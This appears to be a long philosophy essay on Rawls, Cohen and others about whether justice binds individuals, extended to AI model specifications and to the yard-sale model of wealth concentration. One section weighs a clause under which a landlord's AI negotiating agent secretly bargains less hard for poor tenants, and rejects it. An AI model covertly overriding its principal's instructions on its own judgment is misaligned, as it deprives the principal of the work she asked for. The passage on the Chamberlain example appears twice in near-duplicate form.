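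Hodgson's test fits awkwardly with the difference principle, however, because that principle compares how much people have. A badly chosen tax that cost each cleaner $15,000 would be unjust even if he kept control of his life, and the surgeon's refusal to work can cost him as much. Hodgson could answer that the state imposes its taxes on people who never chose to live under them, so it owes them a stricter justification than the surgeon does. That supports holding the surgeon to a lower standard than the state, but it doesn't support exempting her entirely.

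The family case defeats step 4 and the claim that people's choices within the rules can't make a society less just. Step 2 survives only in a weaker form. Someone who asks for higher pay may have burdens that others can't assess, or may be waiting for other people to show restraint. But a surgeon does not take the difference principle seriously if she says she accepts it, could easily do more for the cleaners, and regards their position as none of her business. Step 3 must therefore be weakened too, since citizens of a just society could want unequal pay, but only within a limit. Rawls could accept that conclusion if he had a separate principle for individuals that set the limit, whereas Cohen thinks the difference principle should set it.

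## Whether institutions and individuals answer to different principles

The dispute over which principle should limit the surgeon's greed shows that the idea of a division of moral labor is ambiguous. People who accept the idea have different reasons for dividing moral labor between institutions and individuals.

Suppose a fire breaks out in an apartment building. A mother runs to her own child's room, while the fire brigade starts with whoever is in most danger. On a practical reading of this division, everyone ought to save as many people as possible, and mothers and firefighters do that best by acting differently. If the fire engine never arrives, then on this view the mother has the same reason the brigade would have had to go back for the neighbors. On another reading, which philosophers call dualism, fire brigades owe everyone equal treatment but mothers do not. On the pluralist reading,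 the mother acts out of love and the brigade out of fairness, and neither value explains the other.

Dualists hold that designing institutions and deciding how to behave "require, at the fundamental level, two different kinds of practical principle". Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, calls Rawls the most influential dualist. Rawls warned that the principles for institutions "must not be confused with the principles which apply to individuals" (quoted in the review essay *Kok-Chor Tan, Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, 2013).

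### A surgeon under an unjust tax

The three readings are easiest to tell apart when institutions fail. Imagine a city with 1,000 surgeons who earn $300,000 each and 4,000 cleaners who earn $20,000 each, as before. Suppose justice requires a 40 percent tax on surgeons, but the state takes only 10 percent. Each surgeon keeps $270,000 and each cleaner has $27,500.

One surgeon thinks this is unjust. She sets aside $90,000, the extra amount a just tax would have taken from her this year. She can divide it among four cleaners, giving each the $22,500 that the law should have given him, or she can fund a campaign for the 40 percent tax.

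If everyone keeps working as hard, the reform would move $90 million a year to the cleaners. Her $90,000 would therefore do more for them through the campaign than as a direct gift if it adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the reform a year sooner. If it adds only a 1 in 5,000 chance, her donation to the campaign is worth an expected $18,000 to the cleaners, a fifth of what she could give them directly.

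### Murphy's monism

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, the legal philosopher Liam Murphy (1998) defends a version of the practical reading. He argues for monism, the view that any plausible fundamental principle for judging institutions also applies to personal conduct. Despite the name, a monist can believe in many values, such as equality, well-being and liberty, as long as each applies to both institutions and personal conduct.

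Monism also allows rules that only institutions follow. Murphy's example is the rule that people should pay tax according to their ability to pay. A baker doesn't have to price her bread that way. But if the defense of the tax rule is that large inequalities are bad, the baker has some reason to care about them too.

Murphy can therefore agree with Nagel that institutions such as taxation spare the surgeon from weighing a cleaner's needs at every purchase. That is a good reason to build such institutions, but in Murphy's view it doesn't show that different fundamental principles apply to institutions and individuals.

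Murphy's main argument concerns unjust societies. If injustice is a matter of inequality, people should reduce inequality by whatever means work best. If the surgeon's $90,000 would do five times as much if it went to the cleaners, the surgeon should give it to them. Murphy thinks a dualist has to give it to the campaign anyway. On his account of dualism, justice requires individuals to promote just institutions even if they are sure that they could serve the same aim better directly, and he asks, "How could this be right?"

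Suppose the reform would never pass without the campaign and would last ten years once passed. A 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it passed would make the campaign as good as the gift, and a 1 in 5,000 chance would make it twice as good. The argument therefore does not favor charity in every case, and a monist surgeon has to estimate odds that nobody knows very well.

Monism also leaves open how much she should give. Murphy later argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that beneficence is a collective demand, and that it is unfair to ask people who do their part to do more because others don't do theirs. His view would probably cap her contribution at about $90,000 even if the other 999 surgeons give nothing. *Bringing About Equality* (Marshall 2017) distinguishes three other answers, which the table applies to her after-tax income of $270,000.

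| View | What she gives away | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional thesis: one person's gifts barely affect inequality, so leave it to institutions | Little or nothing | About $270,000 |
| Murphy's collective view | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Fair shares thesis: keep only what an equal distribution would leave her | $194,000 | $76,000 |
| Maximization thesis: give until giving more would worsen inequality | About $242,400 | About $27,600 |

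The last figure is so low because the other surgeons keep their money, which lets her go on reducing inequality until she is almost as poor as the cleaners. Marshall prefers this answer, though he holds only that equality gives her a reason to go that far, which other considerations may outweigh. A monist could accept any of the four answers, including the institutional thesis if institutions were the only effective means. But the effect might not be negligible to the four cleaners, whose income would rise from $27,500 to $50,000.

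### What dualists can say about direct help

If monism doesn't settle what the surgeon owes, dualism may not settle it either. In *A Mooring for Ethical Life*, Melenovsky makes this the main objection to Murphy. Dualists believe that separate principles apply to individuals, but dualism doesn't specify them. A dualist could hold that the surgeon has a duty to promote just institutions and another to relieve hardship, and that the second takes priority when the campaign is nearly hopeless.

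Murphy targets a stronger view, that doing one's part to create just institutions is both necessary and sufficient for meeting one's duties of justice. *Does Global Justice Require More than Just Global Institutions?* concedes that this view seems both too inflexible and too lax, but concludes that it need not be as implausible as it looks. In the surgeon's case, the view is too inflexible because it commits her $90,000 to the campaign when the money would do more good elsewhere, and too lax because, once she has done her part for reform, it lets her spend the rest on herself while the cleaners go on waiting.

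Melenovsky also objects to the word "fundamental". Murphy seems to mean a principle that doesn't rest on any further principle. But Rawls justifies his principles by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, so no principle has to come first. On a literal reading of Murphy's definition, then, Rawls would not be a dualist. This doesn't help Rawls much, because Murphy can drop the word and still ask why the cleaners' poverty, if it is a reason to change the tax law, isn't also a reason for the surgeon to write a check.

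Thomas Pogge, who replied to Cohen and Murphy in 2000, rejects monism but defends a dualism that makes heavy demands on individuals, according to *A pluralistic approach to global poverty* (Knight 2008). In his work on world poverty, he argues that people have a strict negative duty not to uphold injustice, and not to contribute to or profit from the unjust impoverishment of others. In a passage quoted in a Carnegie Council article, he says that people who do so should compensate for it, by helping to reform the unjust institutions or by mitigating the harm. How much they should do depends on how much they contribute to those institutions and benefit from them.

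On this view the surgeon may write the check. She gains $90,000 a year from an unjust law, so giving that money to four cleaners protects them from a harm she profits from, and Pogge would not call it charity. She owes more than a nurse who gains $3,000 from the same law. Pogge and Murphy disagree about a rich surgeon who moved to the city last week. For Pogge, she has nothing to compensate for because she has neither shaped the tax law nor profited from it, though he could still say that she ought to help for other reasons. For a monist like Murphy, she has as much reason as any other surgeon to reduce the inequality, because her money would do the cleaners just as much good.

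Murphy had already considered Pogge's idea that people harm others through the institutions they uphold, and he thought it too weak to justify separate principles. A monist can add that people also harm one another without institutions. The surgeon would owe compensation if she drove carelessly into a cleaner's car, and the same principle seems to cover both cases. Pogge could answer that a principle against harming people is not enough to determine whether a 10 percent tax is unjust, because that requires a standard for tax systems that does not apply to drivers.

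The answer seems good enough to save dualism from Murphy's argument, but in the dualism it saves, individuals have extensive duties toward the victims of unjust institutions. Pogge therefore offers no support to a surgeon who hoped that separate principles would leave her free to enjoy the $90,000.

### Scheffler's plural values

Samuel Scheffler bases the division of moral labor on a conflict in ordinary morality, as Cheng (2020) explains in *Elements of Equality*. Some people may accept a responsibility to help the poor, but many of their culture's prevailing norms do not require it. Those norms direct people's attention mainly to those they know and to commitments they have made. Within broad limits, they let people pursue their own projects even when that means passing up a chance to relieve suffering. Scheffler writes that "the world of individual responsibility is much smaller than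 the world as a whole," while justice and fairness have a much wider reach.

Scheffler thinks it is a mistake to treat justice and equality as a mere means to the values of personal life, or the reverse. A utilitarian who says that parents should favor their children because children do better that way understates what the parents care about. A libertarian might make the opposite mistake by basing a theory of the state entirely on promises and property. Scheffler prefers a social world in which institutions look after justice and equality, so that people can honor the values of personal life without betraying those ideals.

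Scheffler also thinks modern societies make this division of moral labor necessary. Porter (2011), in *Equality and Tradition*, explains what Scheffler calls the "modern predicament", in which no feasible set of rules for personal conduct could guarantee that a complex society's whole system of cooperation is fair. For example, even if everyone in the city were honest, generous to friends and kind to patients, the cleaners could still be earning $27,500.

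For a pluralist, the surgeon's two options may differ in more than how much money the cleaners receive. Suppose that one of the four has cleaned her ward for ten years and his boiler has just broken down. If she pays for a new one, she acts on the norms of personal life, whereas if she funds the campaign, she acts as a citizen who owes fair terms to 4,000 people, most of whom she will never meet. Comparing $90,000 with $18,000 leaves out this difference. But pluralism doesn't settle which option she should choose, and the institutions that were supposed to make the choice unnecessary have failed.

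Véronique Munoz-Dardé, who replied to Scheffler in the same symposium, doubts that politics has values of its own. Her *Equality and Division* (2005) questions whether equality is valuable in itself, and argues that egalitarians who think it is take on the worst elements of utilitarianism without its intuitive appeal. A standard example shows why someone might think this. If equality were good in itself, it would be in some way good to burn the surgeon's money until she was as poor as the cleaners, even if no cleaner gained anything. Utilitarians would at least object that this made nobody better off.

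Munoz-Dardé keeps equality as a political ideal but wants to explain it with values that people already recognize in personal morality. For instance, one could say that the 10 percent tax is wrong because it leaves some people at the mercy of others, or takes advantage of their weakness. People object to these things in a marriage or a friendship too. If she is right, institutions may still have a special job, but describing it would not require a special class of political values.

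Her criticism damages Scheffler's view if he needs equality to be an ultimate value that only politics can realize. He could probably rely on a weaker claim. Even if fairness between citizens and fairness between friends were the same value, the modern predicament would still exist, because friends can see whether they are treating each other fairly and citizens often can't. But that defense moves him toward the practical reading, on which institutions matter because individuals cannot achieve fairness alone.

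Cheng has a different reason for finding Scheffler's line between personal and political values too sharp. People who think that rich parties have too much influence over elections will probably want the law to cap donations, and they may also conclude that they should not donate to a party that is already too rich. The same concern for political equality then guides both the laws they support and their own donations. Cheng instead defends Rawls by appealing to freedom. In his reading of Rawls, citizens have a basic interest in forming, revising and pursuing their own plans of life, and once they have complied with just institutions, this interest takes priority over further gains in equality.

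### When the rules are just

Now suppose the campaign succeeds. The tax rises to 40 percent, no other tax would do more for the cleaners, and the surgeon is negotiating her salary for next year.

On the practical reading, the new law has relieved the surgeon of most of the work of justice but has not changed her reasons. If she could easily accept less and leave the cleaners better off, the principle that justified the tax is also a reason to do so. Murphy and Cohen agree about this. In *Where the Action Is*, Cohen says that anyone who cares about social justice has to look at coercive institutions, other social structures, the social ethos and the choices of individuals. The prerogative he allows still limits how much the surgeon has to give up.

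Dualists can reach almost any conclusion about how much pay a hospital doctor may demand, depending on which principles for individuals they accept. A dualist who accepts little beyond Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions can hold that she may ask for whatever the hospital will pay, while one who also accepts a principle against taking unreasonable advantage of others cannot. Cohen objects to the first kind of dualist, and to any dualist who accepts a limit on greed but denies that this limit has anything to do with the justice of her society.

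Scheffler's division of moral labor leaves room for the values of personal life, and wanting to have as much as possible is not obviously one of them. A surgeon who asks for higher pay so that her mother can stay in her own home is acting on such a value. If she asks because a colleague has a bigger house, she breaks no principle for institutions, but Scheffler's position doesn't justify her request.

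Cohen could accept nearly all of this, and Melenovsky notes that Cohen often seems to believe in several fundamental values. But Cohen would deny that any of these values applies only to institutions, and the difference between love and fairness doesn't show that one does. The surgeon can love her mother and still notice what her salary demand will cost the cleaners.

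## Whether model specifications are subject to principles of justice

A model specification is harder to classify than an institutional choice, such as a legislature setting a tax rate, or a personal one, such as a surgeon naming her salary. It resembles a firm's internal policy, because a private company writes it to decide how its own product should behave. But it also resembles a law, because it covers dealings with millions of people, and a custom, because it reaches them through many small exchanges. The classification matters because Rawls's principles do not apply directly to a firm's policies, while Cohen would extend them to customs.

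### What the current documents ask of models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", which would cover a tenant facing a landlord's agent. Anthropic similarly distinguishes Claude's principals from "those whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as third parties in a conversation.

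In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as "OpenAI's goal, not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The revised Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), similarly warns against a model that "privately decides" what "future society should choose". This is a division of moral labor within a company's product, in which the model serves the user and someone else looks after society.

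OpenAI addresses fairness mainly through openness. It publishes the Spec partly so that people can understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is" and object if they think the treatment is unfair. In the same account, OpenAI opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", but states this as a company aim, not as an instruction to models. Anthropic, by contrast, instructs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also set red lines to protect human safety and human rights, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the revision. None of these provisions gives a landlord's agent a way to decide where between $1,800 and $1,950 the rent should fall.

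### Gabriel's two grounds

Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles already apply to some AI systems. He regards the basic structure as a set of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce a stable practice. For example, when a parole board starts to use risk scores, the scores change how officials decide, and so who goes free. Credit scores can even help cause the defaults they predict. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observes that when a lender labels a borrower a bad risk and charges them more, the borrower becomes more likely to default.

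Gabriel thinks the software that now helps make welfare, credit and insurance decisions meets two of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice to institutions. One is that a society needs them to maintain background justice, and these decisions are part of maintaining it. The other is that they profoundly affect people's life chances, as a system does if it can end a family's food subsidy.

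Gabriel concludes that whoever deploys systems that meet these grounds needs a public rationale, because a company's private goals are not enough to justify them. Developers should also test the systems beforehand and explain their performance without technical language. Requiring a public rationale would rule out some of the reasons that now shape specifications. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the Spec's three goals, and Anthropic's more specific guidelines reflect commercial viability and reputation. Those are ordinary reasons for a company that sells a shopping assistant, but they could not justify how a model decides who gets public housing.

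Gabriel's standard for the worst-off is stricter still. Suppose a city gives its poorest families an average of $2,000 a year in emergency rent aid. It can adopt an AI system that would raise the average to $2,300 by finding more of the eligible families, or one with a different design that would raise it to $2,600. The first improves on the status quo, but it fails the difference principle if the second is feasible and does not harm the same families in some less obvious way. Gabriel denies that developers can ignore this and leave redistribution to the tax system. Some inequalities are easier to prevent than to repair, and a later payment may not restore the self-respect of someone a system has treated badly.

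He is more cautious about AI outside such institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems probably affect people profoundly, but he is unsure whether they play a part in background justice, and he calls the case for extending the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". He thinks their developers nonetheless have "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not subvert them.

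The landlord's agent seems to belong in this uncertain area. It produces some of the housing market results that a system for allocating rent aid helps to correct. The same model can do both jobs, so Gabriel's argument applies most clearly to particular uses of a model, and to a specification only insofar as it governs those uses.

### Whether developers should leave justice to the state

Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* describes an opposing position, based on traditional Rawlsian thinking, that justice applies to the background rules of social and economic life, and to technology only indirectly, when major institutions use or regulate it. On this view, developers need not promote justice or seek democratic input, and if they try to, they may be guilty of an "illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". Lechterman does not treat this view as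 adequate, and thinks that AI calls for "at best, a major upgrade" to theories of the division of moral labor.

The way developers write these documents helps explain the worry about privatization. Anthropic's constitution names five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Both companies take outside feedback, but a tenant has no vote. A landlord who dislikes a model's rules can switch to another model, while the tenant has to deal with whichever one the landlord chose. Even if the developers applied the difference principle correctly, she could ask who authorized them to apply it to her.

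In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) gives a different reason for restraint. He thinks developers too often treat AI as new moral ground and overlook norms that a field has worked out over decades. Some mental health chatbots, for example, have shared information that a therapist would have kept confidential. Old norms can be wrong, and he advocates only a moderate conservatism. For leases, his approach would start from what people already expect of a human letting agent, which is loyalty to the landlord and truthfulness to everyone else.

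But a developer cannot avoid affecting how the gains from a bargain are divided. A model negotiating rent under vague instructions has to bargain somehow, and any default will shift some money between landlords and tenants. Nagel similarly argued that when a state sets a tax rate of zero, that is also a policy. His view doesn't fully apply to developers, who have no duty to secure a just distribution of income across a whole society. Still, a developer that says it leaves justice to the law has to give some reason for the default it picked. The traditional position is more convincing as a reason to limit what developers may impose than as a reason for them to ignore the effects of their choices.

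### Cohen's test

A specification falls outside the basic structure if that structure consists only of coercive law, as on the first side of Cohen's dilemma, because no one is legally punished for using a different model. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, likens Claude's constitution to a traditional one, partly because its values override Anthropic's other policies and users' instructions. But those values have priority only within Anthropic's products, and Anthropic does not intend the constitution as "a rigid legal document".

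Cohen would call this exclusion arbitrary if specifications affect people as deeply as the laws Rawls includes. Some clauses might, but others would not. Suppose agents running on one model negotiate 10,000 leases a year with a city's poorer tenants, and a new default raises the average rent by $20 a month. Together the tenants pay an extra $2.4 million a year, but each pays $240, which hurts but does not control the course of a tenant's life. A clause on how the model screens applicants could decide whether an applicant gets a home at all.

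A developer can rewrite its model specification whenever it likes, whereas nobody can repeal a custom. If deliberate control is a reason to assess the justice of laws before that of customs, it is also a reason to assess the justice of specifications.

The other side of the dilemma is that the basic structure includes institutions that people's conduct sustains, in which case Cohen applies justice to that conduct too. A specification affects tenants only through the model's training and landlords' instructions, some of which can override it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. If leases negotiated by agents left the poorest tenants worse off, Cohen could therefore criticize the landlords' instructions as well as the developer's default.

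When a developer edits a specification and trains a model on it, every copy of that model changes. The developer is therefore choosing a pattern of conduct, as a legislature does, and also can't plead, as the surgeon could, that it is only one of thousands.

These comparisons support judging a specification clause by clause. Rawls's principles should apply where a model does the work of a major institution, such as allocating housing aid. Elsewhere, the developer has more freedom, but it still owes people outside the company a reason for any pattern in the model's behavior that it could foresee and easily change.

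### Whether anyone can check

A published specification seems to avoid Andrew Williams's objection that people can't check who complies with an ethos of restraint. The specification's demands are in writing, and researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than they could test a surgeon. They could run the same lease negotiation a thousand times, changing only the tenant's income, and compare the rents.

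The written demands are not always exact. OpenAI wants rules clear enough that two readers would usually agree on whether an answer breaks them. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it acknowledges that rules "make violations easier to identify". A tenant who thinks Claude was inconsiderate may struggle to show that it departed from the constitution. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

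In an interview with Lawfare, Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, explained that publishing it lets outsiders tell whether a model's bad behavior was intended or a mistake in training. But a published document isn't evidence that the model follows it. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, warns that a developer could respond to public criticism by changing the document and leaving the model as it was.

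Available measurements show that models comply substantially but not completely with their developers' specifications. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The newest reasoning model in the group, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87 percent. An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), covered 16 models from six developers. The best Anthropic model averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and the best OpenAI model averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's Spec.

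Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday scenarios and didn't weight their prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise, so a score of 87 percent doesn't mean that 13 percent of tenants would get improper treatment. Their public tests also cover only text conversations, not models acting as agents, although OpenAI tests agents internally. Chan found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent, similarly did not clearly evaluate whether the model stayed within the scope its user had agreed to. Neither set of scores is much evidence of how a model bargains over a lease.

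Models also differ in how well they follow the same text. On a scale from −3 to +3, Anthropic scored its Claude Mythos Preview at +1.36 for honesty under the constitution, while Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, scored below zero on two related measures. An edit to the text therefore has its full effect only on models whose training reflects it. When training goes wrong, every copy of a model can repeat the same mistake, whereas one surgeon's greed affects only her own conduct.

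So specifications partly answer Williams's objection. They make restraint much easier to test than a human ethos does, but most such tests of bargaining agents have yet to be published. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers are now publishing specifications but have had little independent guidance on how to write them. Demands for proof could make specifications worse because, as Chan notes, developers under pressure to show high compliance might write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones.

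### Should agents go easy on weaker parties?

Suppose a developer is considering a clause on bargaining. Under the clause, if the other side is clearly poorer than the principal and less able to walk away, the agent would settle near its estimate of the middle of the range in which both gain. In the lease case, the rent would be $1,875 a month instead of the $1,940 that hard bargaining might get, saving a poor tenant $780 a year.

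Cohen's argument gives the developer a reason to add the clause. A norm of restraint might spread slowly among people, if at all, but a developer could introduce one by changing a document and retraining a model. The clause would also help where the background rules are poor and a tenant can't wait for a legislature to improve them. Since the developer has to choose a default, it could reasonably prefer one that costs a large property firm $780 to one that costs a cleaner the same amount.

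One argument against the clause is that the agent often can't tell who is weaker. If pleading poverty lowers the rent, tenants' agents will learn to plead poverty, and the landlord's agent will have to ask for proof of income that some tenants would rather keep private. Worse, a firm that expects $780 less a year from a poor tenant has a reason to rent to someone richer, so the people the clause is meant to help could lose their chance of an apartment.

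The clause also makes the agent work against its principal. If a landlord asked for the best rent and got $1,875 without knowing that the agent had held back, she could fairly say that the developer had given away her money. Disclosing the clause removes the deception, but if landlords can switch it off, the greediest are the most likely to do so. If they can't, a private company has imposed a transfer that no legislature approved, which would come to $7.8 million a year over 10,000 leases.

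Then there are rivals. A firm with 100 poor tenants would lose $78,000 a year under the clause, which is a good reason to buy a model without it. The rival's agent might bargain harder than the original ever did. In this example, though, it could take at most another $10 a month, because the tenant walks away above $1,950. If a share *s* of landlords keep the moderated model and the rest switch to one that takes the full $1,950, poor tenants gain on average when

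65 × *s* is greater than 10 × (1 − *s*).

That holds if more than about 13 percent of landlords stay, so the clause isn't pointless just because many landlords might switch. The calculation leaves out tenants whom landlords turn away. A dishonest rival could also do more damage by lying about other vacancies, which might raise the most a tenant is willing to pay. The developer would also lose customers, and with them its influence over how agents treat tenants in other respects.

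On balance, a specification should not make agents give poorer parties a fixed or hidden discount. The incentive to reject poor tenants and the developer's lack of authority seem to be more serious problems than competition from rivals. The developer can still require honesty, forbid agents to exploit someone's confusion, and make the principal choose how hard to bargain. Before listing the apartment, for example, the agent could ask the landlord whether she wants the highest rent she can get or a fair rent and a tenant who is likely to stay.

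The model should ask the question as a plain choice, without a lecture. OpenAI's example of a bad answer is one that responds to a request for a tobacco company's business plan by dwelling on the need to justify the business ethically. Answering the question takes a landlord a few seconds, so few would change models to avoid it. Some would still choose the highest rent, but they would have chosen it themselves, and the developer would no longer be guessing what "get me a good price" means.

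## How fair transactions can add up to unfair background conditions

If every agent in the city were honest, and every landlord had openly decided how hard her agent should bargain, nobody would have grounds to complain about any particular lease. Rawls thought the leases might still add up to unfair background conditions, and that no rule for individual bargains could prevent this.

### Rawls's erosion argument

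Rawls begins with an idea he finds attractive and traces to John Locke: if people start with fair holdings and make agreements without force or fraud, their later holdings are also fair, however many years have passed. He objects that an agreement is fair only if people reach it under fair conditions, and that the agreements themselves can gradually undermine those conditions.

Suppose forty landlords each own one building in the same neighborhood. As they retire, each sells to the highest bidder, which is always the same firm. Every seller gets a good price, and the firm never cheats. But a tenant who turns down the rent on one building no longer has 39 other landlords to try once the firm owns them all, so her lease is not the fair bargain it would have been, although nobody has done anything wrong. A rule for sellers would not have helped much, because no single sale did the damage and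 a retiring landlord can't know what the others will do. Someone has to watch the whole market, and Rawls gives that job to a branch of government.

Rawls thinks wealth in general is likely to accumulate in this way over a long enough period, until the rich have more political influence and their children have much better opportunities than other children. Gabriel adds that market forces left to themselves could make some people so poor that they have to take whatever the rich offer, and that such people can no longer give meaningful consent to the institutions they live under.

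How often fair transactions add up to unfair background conditions, and how unfair those conditions become, are empirical questions. *Rawls and the Market Economy*, published in National Affairs, treats Rawls's framework as valuable but calls his description of American capitalism "almost completely false". If wealth tends to disperse without intervention, institutions have less unfairness to correct.

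### Nozick and the basketball player

Robert Nozick denied that fair agreements need correcting. *The Basic Structure as Subject* takes its account of libertarianism from his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks readers to imagine a distribution they consider just, such as equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. A million fans come over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else.

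In Robert Nozick's example, basketball fans each pay Wilt Chamberlain a quarter to watch him play, and he ends up much richer than anyone else. The fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to spend them this way, and people who stayed home still have all the money they had before. If the first distribution was just, Nozick asks, how could the second be unjust? A state that wanted to keep everyone equal would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back, so he concludes that liberty upsets patterns of distribution.

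A Rawlsian can agree that Chamberlain and his fans did nothing wrong. Rawls applies the difference principle to public rules that people know in advance, rather than using it to preserve a pattern of holdings, so Chamberlain can look up the tax rate before he signs. At 40 percent, he will keep $150,000 of his $250,000, and no official has to interfere when fans pay to watch him. Nozick would reply that each fan owned the whole quarter and could therefore give him all of it. Their central disagreement is whether owning money includes a right to transfer it untaxed. Nozick assumes that it does, whereas Rawls counts property rights among the rules that have to be just.

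Nozick's argument is weaker when applied to the people who stayed home. They have as many dollars as before, but what they can do with those dollars depends partly on what other people have. The example is persuasive partly because it stops after one season. If Chamberlain's heirs buy the forty buildings, a child born decades later will pay them rent without ever having seen him play.

### The yard-sale model

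Chamberlain grew rich because people valued his talent. A simple model of exchange shows that wealth can also concentrate when nobody has any special talent and every trade is fair. Anirban Chakraborti introduced this model, later known as the yard-sale model, in 2002. Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, explains it in his Scientific American article *Is Inequality Inevitable?*.

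When two people trade items of equal value, neither becomes richer. But people misjudge prices, so a little wealth changes hands. In the model, a fair coin flip decides who gains. The amount at stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer party's wealth, since most people avoid bets that could ruin them.

Suppose the fraction is 20 percent, and a tenant with $1,000 trades twice with a landlord who has $100,000. The two trades have four equally likely results.

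| Tenant's two trades | Tenant's wealth | Landlord's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | $1,440 | $99,560 |
| Win, lose | $960 | $100,040 |
| Lose, win | $960 | $100,040 |
| Lose, lose | $640 | $100,360 |

The tenant's average wealth is still $1,000, so the trades are fair in expectation. Yet she ends up poorer in three cases out of four. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each, in either order, leaves her with 96 percent of what she started with. The trades barely affect the landlord, because the first $200 stake is 20 percent of her wealth but only 0.2 percent of his.

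Over a hundred trades, the typical result is fifty wins and fifty losses, which leaves the tenant with

1.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰ = 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

of what she started with, or about $130. To come out ahead she needs at least 56 wins, and her chance of getting them is about 14 percent. The average stays at $1,000 only because a few lucky tenants do extremely well. Someone with sixty wins would have about $7,500. The calculation holds while the tenant remains the poorer party. If she overtook the landlord, his wealth would set the stake and the arithmetic would turn against him.

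The poorer party may still lose money over time even when the odds slightly favor her. In Boghosian's example, a player gains 20 percent of her money on heads and loses 17 percent on tails. If she starts with $100, her expected gain on the first flip is $1.50, but five heads and five tails leave her with $98.02.

When Boghosian's group simulated 1,000 people trading in random pairs, one person eventually held nearly everything. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) states the general theorem that one trader's share almost surely approaches 100% of the wealth, even though no trade changes anyone's expected wealth. Each trade would pass inspection on its own. The model therefore shows that Rawls's worry is coherent, but not that real economies work this way.

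### What the model leaves out

Above all, the yard-sale model leaves out mutual gains from trade. A lease can make both sides better off, whereas a yard-sale trade only moves wealth from one side to the other. Suppose each trade also brings the tenant a benefit worth 2 percent of her wealth, whether she wins or loses the coin flip. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1.22 and a loss by 0.82, so one of each leaves her with slightly more than she started with. A defender of markets can fairly say that many real trades bring a larger benefit.

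This seems to be the most serious objection to using the model against Nozick, but it doesn't refute the erosion argument. Much of what a tenant gains from a lease is a warm place to live, which she uses up instead of saving. The landlord gains from the trade too, so the gap between them can widen while both get richer. Rawls would still object if the gap widened enough to let landlords dominate the city council.

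The basic model also has no wages, production, births or deaths. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, complains that models of this kind lack empirical validation and that researchers have chosen the rules of exchange somewhat arbitrarily. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, want the field to represent economic structure more explicitly.

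Boghosian can answer that an extended version, which allows for redistribution, debt and the advantages of wealth, matches three decades of American wealth data to within a sixth of a percent. The fit is remarkable, but a formula with three adjustable numbers can reproduce the shape of a distribution without describing how it came about. The economist Gabriel Zucman wrote in an email to The Pudding (2022) that the yard-sale model "seems relevant as a simple statistical model of wealth distributions", and the fit doesn't support a much stronger claim.

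### Versions with redistribution

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, add a flat tax on wealth and share the proceeds equally. What a person gains or loses is then

tax rate × (average wealth − own wealth).

If average wealth is $10,000 and the rate is 1 percent, the tenant with $1,000 receives a net $90 and the landlord with $100,000 pays a net $900. With such a tax, wealth settles into a stable, though unequal, distribution instead of collecting in one person's hands. The traders don't have to restrain themselves or know anything about one another, so this illustrates, on a small scale, the division of labor Rawls had in mind.

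The tax has to be large enough, however, if wealth itself brings an advantage, such as cheaper loans or better advice. In a version with a coin biased toward the richer party, a tiny group ends up with a fixed share of all wealth whenever the bias is stronger than the redistribution. That share is

1 − (redistribution ÷ advantage of wealth).

For the United States in 2016, Boghosian estimates redistribution at 0.036 and the advantage of wealth at 0.050. These estimates come from the version of the model that allows for debt, so the formula applies only roughly, but it would put the share at about 28 percent. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) describes the same kind of threshold, a critical rate of redistribution that separates concentrated wealth from a more dispersed distribution.

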